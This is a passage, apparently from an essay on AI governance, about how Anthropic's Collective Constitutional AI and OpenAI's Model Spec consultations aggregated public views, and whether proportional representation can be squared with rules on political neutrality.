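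Polis groups people who vote alike. To select rules, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated share of each group that agrees with a rule. With two groups, a rule that 70% of each supports scores 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A rule that 90% of one group and 20% of the other support scores only 0.18. Group size is not part of the formula, so a large group cannot outvote a small one. The score favors rules that both groups support, but it does not reserve a share of the selected rules for those that only one group wants.

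In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers then fine-tuned a model to follow the rules the public chose and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. It was a research model, but the exercise led Anthropic to add one principle, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3, released in 2024.

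OpenAI has consulted people about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. It reported that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this work as one way to keep people in control of how AI behaves.

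Neither exercise gave groups influence in proportion to their size. Anthropic used a score that measured agreement across groups, and OpenAI's staff decided which changes to adopt. Both companies learned what people wanted, but a minority that disagreed with the result had no right to have part of it reflect their views.

### Political neutrality

Rules on political neutrality can conflict with proportional representation. A US executive order issued in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

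Whether a proportional system is neutral depends on the test. Suppose a population splits 70/30 on a tax. A model that draws its answers in proportion to these views gives every user a partisan answer, so it fails a test that requires each answer to be neutral. It also fails a test that requires equal support for both sides across many answers, because it favours the larger side 70% of the time. A slate that describes both positions and how much support each has takes no side, so it is the easiest proportional format to defend as neutral.

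Measuring neutrality requires a reference population too. Gaebler and colleagues had a language model judge whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer more, and treated the midpoint as neutral. An answer at that midpoint might seem clearly partisan in a country where the political centre is different.
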